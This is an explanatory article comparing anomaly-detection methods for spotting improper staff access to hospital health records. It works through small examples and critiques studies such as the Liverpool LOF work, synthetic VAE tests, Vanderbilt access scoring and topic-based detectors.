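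For the same five staff, with a radius of 2 and a minimum of three points, the people with 10, 11, 12 and 13 records are all core points, and the person with 20 is noise. If the radius is 7, she is within range of the colleague with 13, so she becomes a border point of the cluster and there are no outliers.

The same radius applies to everyone. The four bed managers form a cluster only if the radius is at least 20, and the nurse counts as noise only if it is below 7, so any radius that flags the nurse also flags all four bed managers.

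DBSCAN gives no score, so a privacy officer with 50 noise points cannot tell from the output which to look at first. It can also miss staff who misuse records in the same way. If the minimum number of points for a cluster is five, five clerks who all look up their neighbours' records in a similar pattern form a cluster and disappear from the list. To choose the radius, analysts usually plot every point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in order of size and look for the bend in the curve, but two analysts may put the bend in different places.

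### Isolation Forest: counting random cuts

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) uses random cuts to separate each point from the rest, on the principle that an unusual point takes fewer cuts to separate. Most methods instead describe normal activity first and then look for departures from it.

Isolation forest takes a small random sample of the data and picks a feature at random. It splits the sample in two at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It repeats the process on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit, then builds more trees from other samples. By default, *IsolationForest* in Weka, a free machine-learning package, builds 100 trees from 256 points each.

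With the five staff, the first cut falls somewhere between 10 and 20. Seven times in ten it falls between 13 and 20, which isolates the busy nurse at once. On average she takes 1.3 cuts to isolate, and the person with 12 records takes 3.4. The score is:

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) ÷ c(m))

Here E(h(x)) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and m is the sample size. The term c(m) is the number of cuts that a typical point needs in a random tree of that size, so that scores from different sample sizes are comparable:

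c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1) ÷ m, where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i

The typical number of cuts needed to isolate a point, c, is 2.57 for five people and about 10.2 for 256. A point that needs c cuts scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the number of cuts approaches zero. The nurse with 20 records scores 0.70 and the colleague with 12 scores 0.40. The colleague with 10 scores higher than the one with 12, at 0.50, because a point at the edge of a group is easier to cut off than one in the middle, even if nothing is odd about it.

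Including the bed managers weakens the result. In the group of nine, the nurse and the busiest bed manager both score 0.61. The first cut now usually falls in the wide gap between the two roles, so it takes more cuts to separate the nurse from her four ward colleagues. Unlike LOF, Isolation Forest doesn't compare a point's spacing with that of its neighbours. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that it is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, which lie apart from everything else. Someone who is unusual only for her own role may not be isolated in that sense.

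Each cut also uses only one feature. On most wards, staff who make more accesses also see more patients. Someone with many accesses to few patients may therefore have an unusual combination of counts even though each count is ordinary, and single-feature cuts can be slow to separate that person. Later versions address some of these problems, for example by combining features in each cut. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) surveys several, including Extended Isolation Forest and iNNE.

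### What LOF found in Liverpool

Boddy and colleagues applied LOF to the whole Liverpool log, which runs from 28 February 2016 to 21 August 2017. They scored every login, patient and device on its duration figures. For staff they left out the number of accesses, so a login's score depends only on the distribution of its screen times. They did not flag the busiest login, which had 32,557 accesses.

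The researchers set k to 5, half the minimum that Breunig and colleagues advise. They computed an LOF score for each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten features and averaged the scores. The formula breaks down when several points have identical values, because the density becomes infinite. The researchers replaced the resulting undefined scores with 1 and infinite scores with 2, so an infinite score counted for less than a finite score of 3.

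The researchers also set the threshold themselves, treating any average above 2 as anomalous. This flagged 10 of 1,515 users, 122 of 72,878 patients and 12 of 2,270 devices. The highest scores were 4.36 for a user, 9.41 for a patient and 4.86 for a device. The 144 flagged people and devices make up 0.19% of the 76,663 scored. The paper describes them as 144 anomalous behaviours among a million log lines, although each person or device accounts for many lines. Its overall figure of 0.45% is the average of the three separate percentages, which gives the 2,270 devices as much weight as the 72,878 patients.

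LOF also flagged 102 combinations of screens, but the researchers set this result aside. The log combines several screens into one entry, so about 100 real functions appeared as 13,722 combinations. The highest-scoring combination occurred only twice.

A flag on a user can cover up to 18 months of that login's accesses, and the score does not show which ones to check. A flag on a patient means that the lengths of time staff had that patient's record open form an unusual pattern. A privacy officer would then have to work out who opened the record and whether any of them had a reason to. Many of these patterns rest on very little data, since half of the patients had four accesses or fewer.

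In his doctoral thesis, *A Machine Learning Framework for Securing Patient Records*, Boddy (2019) scored single log lines by averaging the scores of the user, patient and device involved. The two highest-scoring lines in May 2017 came from one user, who opened the record of a patient last admitted in 2011 twice in one night, at 01:40 for 23 minutes and at 02:46 for 29 minutes. The hour and the admission date make these views look worth asking about, but neither affected the score. Both lines scored 3.89 because the patient scored 9.32, while the user and device scored close to 1. Any ordinary user who opened that record on an ordinary device, including the patient's own doctor, would have produced a line that scored almost as high.

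In a run on six months of data, the user with the highest score, 16.95, had made only one access, which lasted 5,703 seconds (about 95 minutes). The user's mean, median, minimum and maximum access times were therefore all the same, which put the login far from everyone else's. The most likely explanation is that somebody left a screen open.

Someone had to load new data and run the calculation manually, so scoring did not happen in real time. Nobody confirmed any of the flags as misuse. Boddy writes that the partner hospital could not verify the results because nobody could turn the codes back into names for this work. The study therefore shows that LOF can produce a short list from a large log, but not how many people on the list had done anything wrong, so its precision and recall are unknown.

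### More data, different outliers

Boddy ran the same method, with the same k and threshold, on three stretches of the log.

| Period | Log lines | Users flagged | Patients flagged | Devices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 60,454 | 14 of 828 | 82 of 11,068 | 7 of 1,123 |
| July to December 2016 | 340,687 | 5 of 1,120 | 108 of 35,159 | 5 of 1,671 |
| All 18 months | 1,007,727 | 10 of 1,515 | 122 of 72,878 | 12 of 2,270 |

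One month of logs produced more flagged users than 18 months did. This is partly because one long access can easily make a user with few accesses look like an outlier, and more users have few accesses in a single month.

The highest-scoring lines also changed. Boddy compared the top 100 lines from the six-month run with the top 100 from the 18-month run, and only 14 were in both. Two thirds of the longer log falls outside the six months, so about 34 would match if unusual lines were spread evenly and the scores were stable. The line from the user with a single access ranked first in the six-month run but was not in the 18-month top 100. The top line in the 18-month run, from 26 September 2016, fell within the six months but was not in that run's top 100. Its combination of screens scored 5.8 in the six-month data and 13.3 after Boddy added another year.

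Boddy reasonably explains that extra data can make some activity look more typical and other activity rarer. So whether an access from September 2016 counts as suspicious can depend on what other people did in 2017.

The choice of which scores to average had an even larger effect. In the six-month run, 115 lines scored above 2 when the average included the score for the combination of screens, and 1,250 did when it was left out. After discussing the results with the hospital, Boddy preferred to leave it out.

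### When two methods disagree

Hurst, Boddy and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Privacy Violation Detection in Healthcare Critical Infrastructures*, ran DBSCAN and LOF on the 18-month log. They scored 90,385 IDs for users, patients, devices and combinations of screens. DBSCAN flagged 102 IDs (23 users, 35 patients, 21 devices and 23 combinations), and LOF flagged 358.

The two totals depend heavily on the settings. For DBSCAN, the researchers read a radius of 2.1 off a plot of distances. For LOF, they lowered the threshold from the earlier study's 2 to 1.2 after inspecting the scores visually and consulting the hospital. At the threshold of 2, the earlier study had flagged 246 IDs if the combinations of screens are included. The two studies may have used different software, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but the log gives no reason to prefer 1.2 to 2. Hurst and colleagues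 expected to refine the figure.

Hurst and colleagues do not report how many IDs appear on both lists, and the number cannot be worked out from the totals. Boddy's thesis gives a partial answer for May 2017.

| IDs in the May 2017 log | Flagged by DBSCAN | Flagged by LOF (score above 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 828 users | 15 | 14 |
| 11,068 patients | 14 | 82 |
| 1,123 devices | 88 | 7 |

DBSCAN flagged 15 users and LOF flagged 14, but the two lists share at most four names, because none of the ten users with the highest LOF scores is on DBSCAN's list. A hospital would therefore have questioned mostly different staff depending on which method it used. One user DBSCAN flagged was among the ten busiest of the month, with 807 accesses, the longest lasting just over two hours.

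DBSCAN and LOF can flag different staff, largely because they measure different things. DBSCAN applies one radius to everybody and flags anyone far from any dense group. LOF can flag someone close to a very tight group, and ignore someone far from any dense group whose neighbours are equally spread out. Breunig and colleagues warned that the points a clustering algorithm leaves as noise depend strongly on the algorithm and its settings.

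Whether an access is labelled anomalous depends on the person's behaviour and on the features, period, value of k and threshold that analysts choose, but these choices don't affect whether the access was improper. This matters most when an alert reaches a manager, who may take "anomalous" as a finding about the employee. A hospital with no snooping could still get a list of anomalous staff, because some people's figures will always be more unusual than others'.

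Hurst and colleagues recommend LOF because its scores let a privacy officer start with the most unusual cases. That is a sensible reason based on convenience, but they had no confirmed cases with which to compare accuracy. They also argue that the risk of missing misuse is minimal, since a missed access would have to fit the hospital's normal pattern of use. But ordinary snooping fits that pattern, since a quick lookup takes well under the five minutes that the hospital considers typical.

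Both methods can be useful even though they disagree, because one finds people who are far from everyone and the other finds people who are out of line with similar people. A hospital could reasonably want to know about both. It might also review only the people whom both methods flag, which would give a much shorter list. In Liverpool, however, that agreement would have been weak evidence, because both methods used the same duration figures, which are distorted when a computer is left on over lunch.

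The hospital already had a commercial monitoring product, FairWarning, with alerts for staff who look up relatives, colleagues, neighbours or themselves. It used home addresses and job titles, which the hospital withheld from Boddy to protect staff privacy. He next planned a trial on live data with real identities, so that security analysts could check whether each flagged person had a reason to open the record.

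## How do neural networks recognise unusual activity?

A neural network can flag unusual activity by learning to rebuild or predict ordinary log lines. The network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to bring the output as close as possible to a target. After training on months of ordinary log lines, it makes small errors on ordinary activity and larger errors on most other activity, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score.

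### Rebuilding a shift from one number

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses a row, which may describe an access, a session or a shift, into a few numbers. The decoder then rebuilds the whole row from them. The anomaly score is the rebuilding error, where x is the original row, x̂ is the rebuilt one and d is the number of features:

error(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²

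Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average error over all the rows. The network has to compress each row, because if the middle of the network had room for the whole row, the network could learn to copy anything, including the anomalies.

In a hypothetical ward, nurses make about five accesses per patient. Dividing the number of accesses by 100 (x₁) and the number of patients by 20 (x₂) makes the two values roughly equal on most shifts, so one number is enough to describe such a shift. The encoder averages the two values, z = (x₁ + x₂) ÷ 2, and the decoder outputs z for both.

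| Shift | Accesses, patients | Scaled | z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60, 10 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary, plus one look at a neighbour's record | 61, 11 | 0.61, 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| Very busy | 90, 18 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Many accesses, few patients | 90, 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only the last shift raises an alert. Neither of its counts is unusual alone, but the combination is. Isolation Forest can be slow to separate this kind of anomaly because it splits on one feature at a time. The nurse may have spent the day charting for two intensive care patients, or she may have repeatedly opened the notes of someone she knows.

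Looking at a neighbour's record lowers the error, because 61 accesses to 11 patients is closer to the usual ratio than 60 to 10. Bulk copying can also go undetected. A thief who makes 300 accesses to 60 patients' records has scaled values of 3 and 3, which this network rebuilds perfectly. Many real networks cap their output at 1, so they would rebuild the row as 1 and 1 at best, an error of 8. A thief who stays within the range of a busy shift would still go undetected.

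The same method can check whether the person using an account is its owner. *Using Machine Learning for Dynamic Authentication in Telehealth* describes an autoencoder trained only on the genuine user's data, so that an impostor's activity produces a larger reconstruction error. This approach suits detecting the use of stolen passwords, but it has the usual weaknesses of a baseline built from one person's history.

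### The variational autoencoder's two-part loss

A plain autoencoder can memorise training rows by giving each one its own spot among the compressed numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes this harder by having the encoder produce an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each compressed number, instead of a single value. The network draws a random value from the bell curve these define, and the decoder rebuilds the row from the draw. Because the draw differs each time, the decoder has to produce similar rows from neighbouring values.

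Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = error(x) + β × ½ × Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The second part, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 when the two match. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 it is 0.82, so with β = 2 and a rebuilding error of 0.05 the loss is 0.05 + 2 × 0.82 = 1.69. Without this part, the encoder could shrink σ to almost 0 and go back to memorising. If β is too large, the encoder gives every row nearly the same description and the decoder rebuilds even ordinary activity poorly.

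### A test on invented hospital logs

Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) applied a VAE to hospital logs in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (*Scientific Reports*). They had no real logs, so they created 2,000 entries for 50 fictitious users. Each entry has a time, user, role, department, action (view, download or modify) and number of records opened. They made 5% of the entries anomalous by giving them an odd department or an unusually high record count.

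The enlarged dataset has 10,500 entries. Most of the new entries are copies of the originals, with the time shifted by up to 10 minutes and the record count by up to 3. Another 500 are stronger anomalies, made by changing roles and departments, shifting times by up to three hours, and adding 10 to 50 records.

The VAE compressed each entry to 32 numbers and used only the error in rebuilding the entry as its anomaly score. The researchers compared it with Isolation Forest, role-based rules, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training data and flags whatever falls outside. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

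| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| One-class SVM | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Role-based rules | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The VAE caught 106 of the 113 anomalies in the test data and wrongly flagged 9 of 1,887 normal entries. Its F1 score ranged from 0.915 to 0.945 across ten runs with different random starting points.

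The description of the data is inconsistent. The share of anomalies is 5% in the text but 9.5% in a table. The first figure could come from counting only the 500 added anomalies, which are about 5% of the 10,500 entries. The second could come from also counting 500 anomalies among the 10,000 copies, if those kept the original 5%. Neither figure matches the test data, where the share is 5.65%. The test data also has 2,000 entries, although the researchers say they set aside 15% for testing, which would be 1,575.

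The choice of threshold probably helped the VAE. The researchers set it at the 95th percentile of the training errors, so about 5% of entries that resemble the training data will exceed it. If they had trained on normal entries alone, the model should have flagged about 94 of the 1,887 normal test entries, but it flagged nine. This suggests that about 5% of the training data was probably anomalous, which matches the threshold. A real hospital does not know what proportion of its entries are anomalous, but it is surely far below 5%. With Liverpool's 1,900 accesses a day, the same rule would produce about 95 daily alerts, whether or not anyone had snooped.

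The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers describe enlarging the data before splitting it, so near-copies of one entry could end up in both the training and the test data. In their sample entries, normal users open one to four records at a time, so an entry with 10 to 50 extra records is easy to spot. None of the anomalies they describe resembles the most common kind of snooping, a single look at one record during an ordinary shift. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that invented logs may lack the complexity and noise of real ones, so the 0.93 does not predict how well the model would do in a hospital.

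The researchers call their model a Differentially Private Secure VAE. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a system's output. The model adds random noise to the compressed numbers, and the paper gives the formula for how much noise such a limit requires, but the researchers concede that the framework has no formal guarantee. Their practical evidence is also weak. They report the average similarity between different users' compressed numbers as 0.84 in one sentence and as −0.004 a few sentences later, and present both as signs of good privacy.

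### Predicting the next action

A row that summarises a shift says nothing about the order in which things happened. Sequence models keep the order by treating actions in the log much as a language model treats words in a sentence. Given the actions so far, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next action. When the real next action arrives, its score is the surprise:

surprise = −ln p

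An action with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise score of 0.7, compared with 3.0 for a probability of 1 in 20 and 6.9 for 1 in 1,000. If a nurse has just opened a patient's drug chart, recording a dose would score low and exporting a list of patients would score high. The average score over a session is its cross-entropy.

Researchers have trained autoregressive language models on real hospital logs, though to study clinicians' workload and not to find snooping. In *Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs*, Warner, Kannampallil and Kim (2023) used 2019 logs from Epic, a widely used American hospital information system. The logs came from clinicians who had worked in four surgical intensive care units at a large hospital in St. Louis. The researchers split the logs into sessions wherever a clinician paused for more than five minutes, then trained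 nine models with 25 million to 220 million weights on 398,412 examples from 114 clinicians.

The models predicted three things about each event: which of 4,037 actions it was, which patient it concerned and how much time had passed. The best model named the next action correctly 29% of the time, and every model got all three right in less than 2% of cases. Bigger models were not reliably better, since one with 25 million weights beat one with 220 million by 27% to 17%. The models still narrow the choice of action a great deal, and Warner and colleagues put the remaining uncertainty at the equivalent of choosing between about four equally likely actions. Wrong guesses are far too common to justify alerts, so only a very improbable action could be worth one.

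Improbable actions can also be innocent. One of the most surprising sessions in Warner and colleagues' paper took place on Epic's phone app, which uses its own action names that were rare in the models' training data. In *Measuring cognitive effort using tabular transformer-based language models*, Kim, Warner and colleagues (2024) measured surprise across 5.9 million actions by 65 clinicians from four such units. They expected it to rise when a clinician's attention shifted, and it did in almost every comparison. When senior doctors switched away from their message inbox, surprise was 1.3 standard deviations higher than in matched moments without a switch. When physician assistants and similar staff switched to the inbox, it was 2.4 standard deviations higher. A hospital that based its alert threshold on this measure alone would tend to flag staff who are often interrupted by colleagues.

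The way the model represents patients is a bigger obstacle to finding snooping. Warner and colleagues replaced each patient's number with the order in which the patient came up during the shift. This keeps the vocabulary small and helps the model apply what it has learned to new patients, but a clinician's neighbour then appears only as, for example, the ninth patient of the shift. The model can register that the clinician opened a new record and read the notes, which is routine, but it has no information about whether the clinician had a legitimate reason to do so.

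Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026), in *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, propose a model that would take in more of this context. In their example, an emergency doctor opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log records this in one row, whose meaning depends on the doctor's session, the patient's progress, the team's activity and the stroke procedure. They suggest training one large model on the whole stream to learn how these four are related, then reusing it for many tasks. They argue for building such a model but report no results from one. They cite several studies with encouraging early results, including one that predicted next actions over hundreds of millions of inpatient actions. A smaller study, *Exploring Task Patterns in EHR Workflows* (2025), found that action sequences could be grouped into recognisable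 clinical tasks without any labels.

Eberhard and colleagues are wary of applying such models to individuals. They distinguish studying workflows and teams from evaluating staff, and want any use for discipline or performance scoring treated as high-risk, with separate justification and oversight. Monitoring staff for snooping probably counts as staff evaluation, because an alert about improper access can lead to a disciplinary hearing.

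Security researchers have used similar models to look for misuse, mostly outside hospitals. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on harmless activity from a standard set of simulated office logs, then scored activity by how poorly the model rebuilt it. *Anomaly Detection in Security Logs Using Sequence Modeling*, a study of login records, reports that earlier methods of this kind either had low precision or relied on large language models that were slow and expensive to run. The work closest to a hospital setting is Meneghello's *Security of the Italian Electronic Health Record*, a master's-style project at the University of Padua that proposes a deep-learning detector for the access logs of Italy's national health record.

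### What EHR-BERT was trained on

Papers on snooping often cite a model called EHR-BERT as evidence that language models can detect snooping. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) describes the model as a way to identify abnormal access patterns, and *The use of artificial intelligence for the detection of cyber threats* (2026) credits it with recognising suspicious behaviour.

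*EHR-BERT*, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024, looks for anomalies in sequences of clinical events, the recorded steps in a patient's care, to catch faults in health software that could corrupt records and harm patients. The model hides one event at a time, predicts it from the events on both sides, and flags sequences that depart from the patterns it has learned. Niu and colleagues report fewer false positives than earlier models produced, but they measured these on clinical data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would detect staff who read records without a reason.

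The technique could be applied to access logs, but the model would have to be retrained on them. A model that uses the events both before and after an access cannot score that access until the later events have happened, which is acceptable for a nightly review but too late to stop a bulk export.

### What the extra complexity buys

Neural networks can learn combinations and sequences that nobody specified in advance, and a single model can take in roles, times, departments and actions together. This could be an advantage over averages and counts for staff whose activity follows a strict order, such as pharmacists checking prescriptions. There is little evidence that neural networks find more snooping. Warner, Kim and their colleagues used real logs but did not look for misuse, and Iqbal and colleagues looked for misuse in logs they had generated themselves.

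Simple rules can do better than Iqbal and colleagues' test suggests, in which they caught only half of the anomalies. Hoang simulated 500 sessions of record sharing between hospitals and clinics, 99 of them anomalous, and compared a set of simple rules with Isolation Forest. The rules caught every anomaly with a precision of about 0.85, while Isolation Forest raised fewer alerts but missed some anomalies. Rules work well when the person writing them knows what kind of anomaly to expect, which is usually the case in a simulation. Hoang recommends starting with rules and adding Isolation Forest to rank the cases for review.

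Alerts from rules also include an explanation. A privacy officer who reads "opened the record of a patient discharged 400 days ago, at 02:00, from another hospital" knows what to ask the nurse. If the alert reads only "error 0.32", the officer still has to write to the nurse, but without knowing why the access was flagged.

### Explaining a high score

The rebuilding error is a sum, so an analyst can see how much each feature adds. For example, the network rebuilt the shift of the nurse with 90 accesses to two patients as 50 accesses to 10 patients. Her error of 0.32 splits into 0.16 for accesses and 0.16 for patients, which is little help because neither feature stands out.

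SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a more general method that works with almost any model. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The analyst chooses a reference row, replaces its values one by one with those of the flagged row, and notes how much the score changes at each step. Since the result can depend on the order of replacement, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Each feature ends up with a contribution φ, and the contributions add up to the whole difference:

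score(flagged row) = score(reference row) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

A typical shift of 50 accesses to 10 patients has an error of 0. Changing the accesses to 90 raises the error to 0.08, and then changing the patients to two raises it by another 0.24. In the opposite order, the change in patients adds 0.08 and the change in accesses adds 0.24. Averaged over both orders, each change contributes 0.16. Starting from other reference shifts that also have an error of 0 gives different contributions.

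| Reference shift | Contribution of 90 accesses | Contribution of two patients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical: 50 accesses, 10 patients | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Quiet: 10 accesses, 2 patients | 0.32 | 0 |
| Busy: 90 accesses, 18 patients | 0 | 0.32 |

A nurse's anomaly score might be explained by her opening records too many times compared with a quiet shift, or by her seeing too few patients compared with a busy one. Both explanations are correct, but a manager might well find the first more damning. Analysts usually average the comparisons over a sample of reference shifts, so the explanation depends on whose shifts are in the sample.

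Replacing values one at a time can also create rows that no hospital would produce, such as one showing a receptionist prescribing drugs. The training data contains no such rows, so the network's errors on them mean little, but those errors still count towards the average. Twenty features also have more than a million combinations, so SHAP software normally estimates the contributions instead of calculating them exactly.

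SHAP explains a model's score, and even an accurate explanation may point to something harmless. Iqbal and colleagues report that the "modify" and "download" actions strongly influenced their model, and treat this as an important risk pattern. But the specific changes they list for their anomalies are to departments, roles, times and record counts. They also mention imitating activities unsuited to a user's role, which may have included modifying or downloading records, but give no details. Alternatively, those actions may have been rarer than viewing in the invented data, which would make them harder to reconstruct whoever performed them, even though modifying records is routine for nurses on a real ward.

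Hoang's SHAP results are easier to act on. The strongest combination was a request made outside normal hours by an organisation that did not hold the patient's record. A privacy officer can check both facts because the simulated log had fields for them. SHAP cannot supply a patient's link to a member of staff if the log has no field for it. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) explains the access instead of the score. It uses software that tries to construct a reason for each access automatically, so that people need only review the ones left unexplained.

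## How can links between staff and patients show that an access is out of place?

When a nurse opens one neighbour's record during an ordinary shift, her activity counts barely change. The access is unusual because it links her to a patient on a ward where she does not work. Software can detect this by comparing her with the other people who opened the record. It can also search the rest of the hospital's data for a reason she might have needed it, such as an appointment or a test order.

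### Staff who share patients

Staff who look after the same patients open the same records, so the log is a rough record of who works with whom, even in a hospital whose staff list is out of date. *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems* (Chen, Nyemba and Malin, 2012) bases the community anomaly detection system (CADS) on this observation. Chen and Malin had presented an early version in 2011. CADS links two members of staff when they open the same patients' records, finds the main groups in the resulting network, and measures how far each person is from the nearest colleagues. It is unsupervised because it learns the groups from the log alone, and it also works on a coded log.

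The next table covers one invented day. Patients A, B and C are on Ward 7, and D, E and F are in maternity. Patient D is Nurse 1's neighbour.

| Staff | A | B | C | D | E | F | Distance from two nearest colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | 0.21 |
| Nurse 2 | ● | ● | ● | | | | 0.16 |
| Ward doctor | | ● | ● | | | | 0.24 |
| Midwife 1 | | | | ● | ● | ● | 0.09 |
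| Midwife 2 | | | | ● | ● | ● | 0.09 |
| Obstetrician | | | | ● | ● | | 0.18 |
| Clerk | ● | | | | | ● | 0.59 |

A common measure of how alike two people's patients are is cosine similarity:

similarity = patients both opened ÷ √(patients the first opened × patients the second opened)

The similarity between two people is 1 if they opened exactly the same records and 0 if they share none, and their distance is 1 minus the similarity. Nurse 1 opened four records and Nurse 2 opened three of the same four, so their similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 3) = 0.87 and their distance is 0.13. The last column gives each person's average distance from their two closest colleagues.

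The clerk stands out, but may code records for every ward. Nurse 1 doesn't stand out, even though she opened her neighbour's record. That access raised her distance from 0.09 to 0.21, which is still below that of the ward doctor, who did nothing unusual. The effect would be much smaller on a real ward. If two nurses had 60 patients in common and one opened a single extra record, the distance between them would be less than 0.01.

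Before measuring distances, CADS breaks the network down into its strongest patterns. This can place two nurses close together if they work with the same doctors, even if they never share a patient. The result is a steadier picture of each person's team, but the score still describes the person's whole activity. CADS is therefore better at detecting a stolen password or bulk copying, where accesses scatter across the hospital, than a single nosy lookup.

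Chen and colleagues tested CADS on three months of logs from a large medical centre, with simulated intruders. They also tested MetaCADS, an extended version that takes account of patients' diagnoses. MetaCADS did best when there were few intruders. When there were many, CADS was the safer choice, because the intruders' patients had common diagnoses, which made the intruders harder to detect. Most hospitals would expect only a few intruders among thousands of staff, which favours MetaCADS, although it needs the diagnoses as well as the log.

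### One patient's record at a time

To catch a single out-of-place lookup, the software has to score the access instead of the person. One way is to take everyone who opened a particular record, average the similarity of every pair, and then recompute the average with one person left out. If the average rises sharply, that person was unlike the others. Four people opened patient D's record in the invented log.

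| Person left out | Average similarity of the rest |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.59 |
| Nurse 1 | 0.88 |
| Midwife 1 | 0.49 |
| Midwife 2 | 0.49 |
| Obstetrician | 0.53 |

Nurse 1 is now conspicuous, although a diabetes nurse whom the midwives had called to the ward would look just the same.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested a method of this kind on 30 weeks of the hospital's logs from 2006, which hold 1,327,500 accesses by 6,015 staff to the records of 130,457 patients. Because nobody knew which of the real accesses were improper, the researchers added invented accesses by randomly chosen staff to the records of randomly chosen patients, and checked whether these scored as more suspicious than the real ones. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen invented access scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so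 random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

When one person made one simulated access, the AUC was about 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative, a more elaborate matrix method. The AUC rose to 0.9 when the person made 30 simulated accesses. In a mixed test with up to 20 intruders, each making up to 100 accesses, it was 0.83.

The result for a single access is the one that matters for ordinary snooping, and it is weak. An AUC of 0.65 means that, on average, 35% of real accesses look more suspicious than the invented one. The Vanderbilt log has about 44,000 accesses a week, so a privacy officer working down the list would typically review about 15,000 others first. The test was also easier than real detection in one respect, because real snoopers don't choose patients at random. If a nurse looked up a neighbour who was a patient on the nurse's own ward, the access would not look out of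 place.

The method also works less well on records that many people open. In the Vanderbilt log, the average similarity fell towards zero as more staff opened a record, because large hospital teams draw on many specialities. Leaving out one person then changes the average very little. After the Nottingham attack, 98 people had opened the records of the three who died, so this weakness affects the kind of case that causes most public concern.

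Graph methods have since advanced, at least in office security. Modell, Larson and colleagues (2022) treat a company's event log as a network of users and the resources they open. They represent each user's place in the network as a list of numbers (an embedding), update it over time, and build a profile of the users who typically open each resource. A new access gets a high anomaly score if the user's embedding is far from that of the nearest typical user. This may not work as well in a hospital, where a patient may stay for three days and have almost no history to compare with, while a shared folder in an office may keep the same users for years. Iqbal and colleagues note that tests on real hospital audit logs are rare.

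### Snoopers who keep to one subject

Tests with random intruders leave out people who are curious about something in particular, such as psychiatric notes. *Modeling and detecting anomalous topic access* (Gupta, Hanson and colleagues, 2013) presents a detector for this case. It uses latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and describes each document as a mixture of topics. In a hospital, a patient's record can be treated as the document, and the diagnoses and treatments as the words. The topics might then correspond to heart disease, pregnancy or mental illness.

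The detector builds a profile of each staff member from the records they open. Suppose a cardiac nurse's reading is 80% heart disease, 10% pregnancy and 10% mental illness, and a colleague's is 70%, 20% and 10%. The straight-line distance between their profiles is 0.14. A third nurse on the ward, at 40%, 10% and 50%, is 0.57 from the first and 0.51 from the second. Like the outlier methods, the detector scores staff by their distance from their nearest neighbours, but it compares what their patients have in common instead of how many there are, so two cardiac nurses can have similar profiles without sharing a patient.

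*Modeling and detecting anomalous topic access in EMR audit logs* (Gupta, 2013), the master's thesis on the same work, describes four months of data from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. In that time, 8,000 users made over 5 million accesses to the records of 14,000 patients, or more than 350 accesses per patient. Detection was strong for roles that a few topics describe well and weaker for staff who work across many. The method would therefore detect a cardiac nurse who starts reading psychiatric notes much more easily than a ward clerk or a pharmacist who does the same. It is unsupervised, but like CADS it scores people, so one look at a neighbour's record would hardly change the nurse's profile, especially if the neighbour has a heart condition.

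### Learning from labelled violations

*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) adapts a technique that online shops use for recommendations. A shop predicts how a customer would rate a product from past ratings by that customer and others. The model instead predicts the probability that a particular staff member's access to a particular patient's record breaks hospital policy, rather than predicting who ought to open which record.

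The formula adds up several terms and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

probability = f(w·φ + α·β + γ + δ + μ), where f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

μ is the general level of violations, and γ and δ are adjustments for the member of staff and the patient. The term w·φ accounts for known facts about the access, such as whether the two people share a surname. The term α·β multiplies characteristics of the member of staff by characteristics of the patient, and the model learns both sets from the examples. If μ is −4 and everything else is 0, the probability of a violation is about 0.02. If people have snooped in the patient's record before (δ = 1.5) and the pairing adds 2, the total is −0.5 and the probability rises to 0.38.

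The method needs examples of proper and improper accesses, so it is not unsupervised. The data came from two hospitals in Boston, which logged 34.1 million accesses in six months of 2009. Security experts labelled 1,504 of these and judged about one in eight to be violations. Labelling a single access could take phone calls, emails and an interview with the staff member's supervisor. Most staff and patients have no labelled accesses, so the model pools similar people into clusters. For example, a new cardiologist starts with the characteristics that the model has learned for cardiologists in general.

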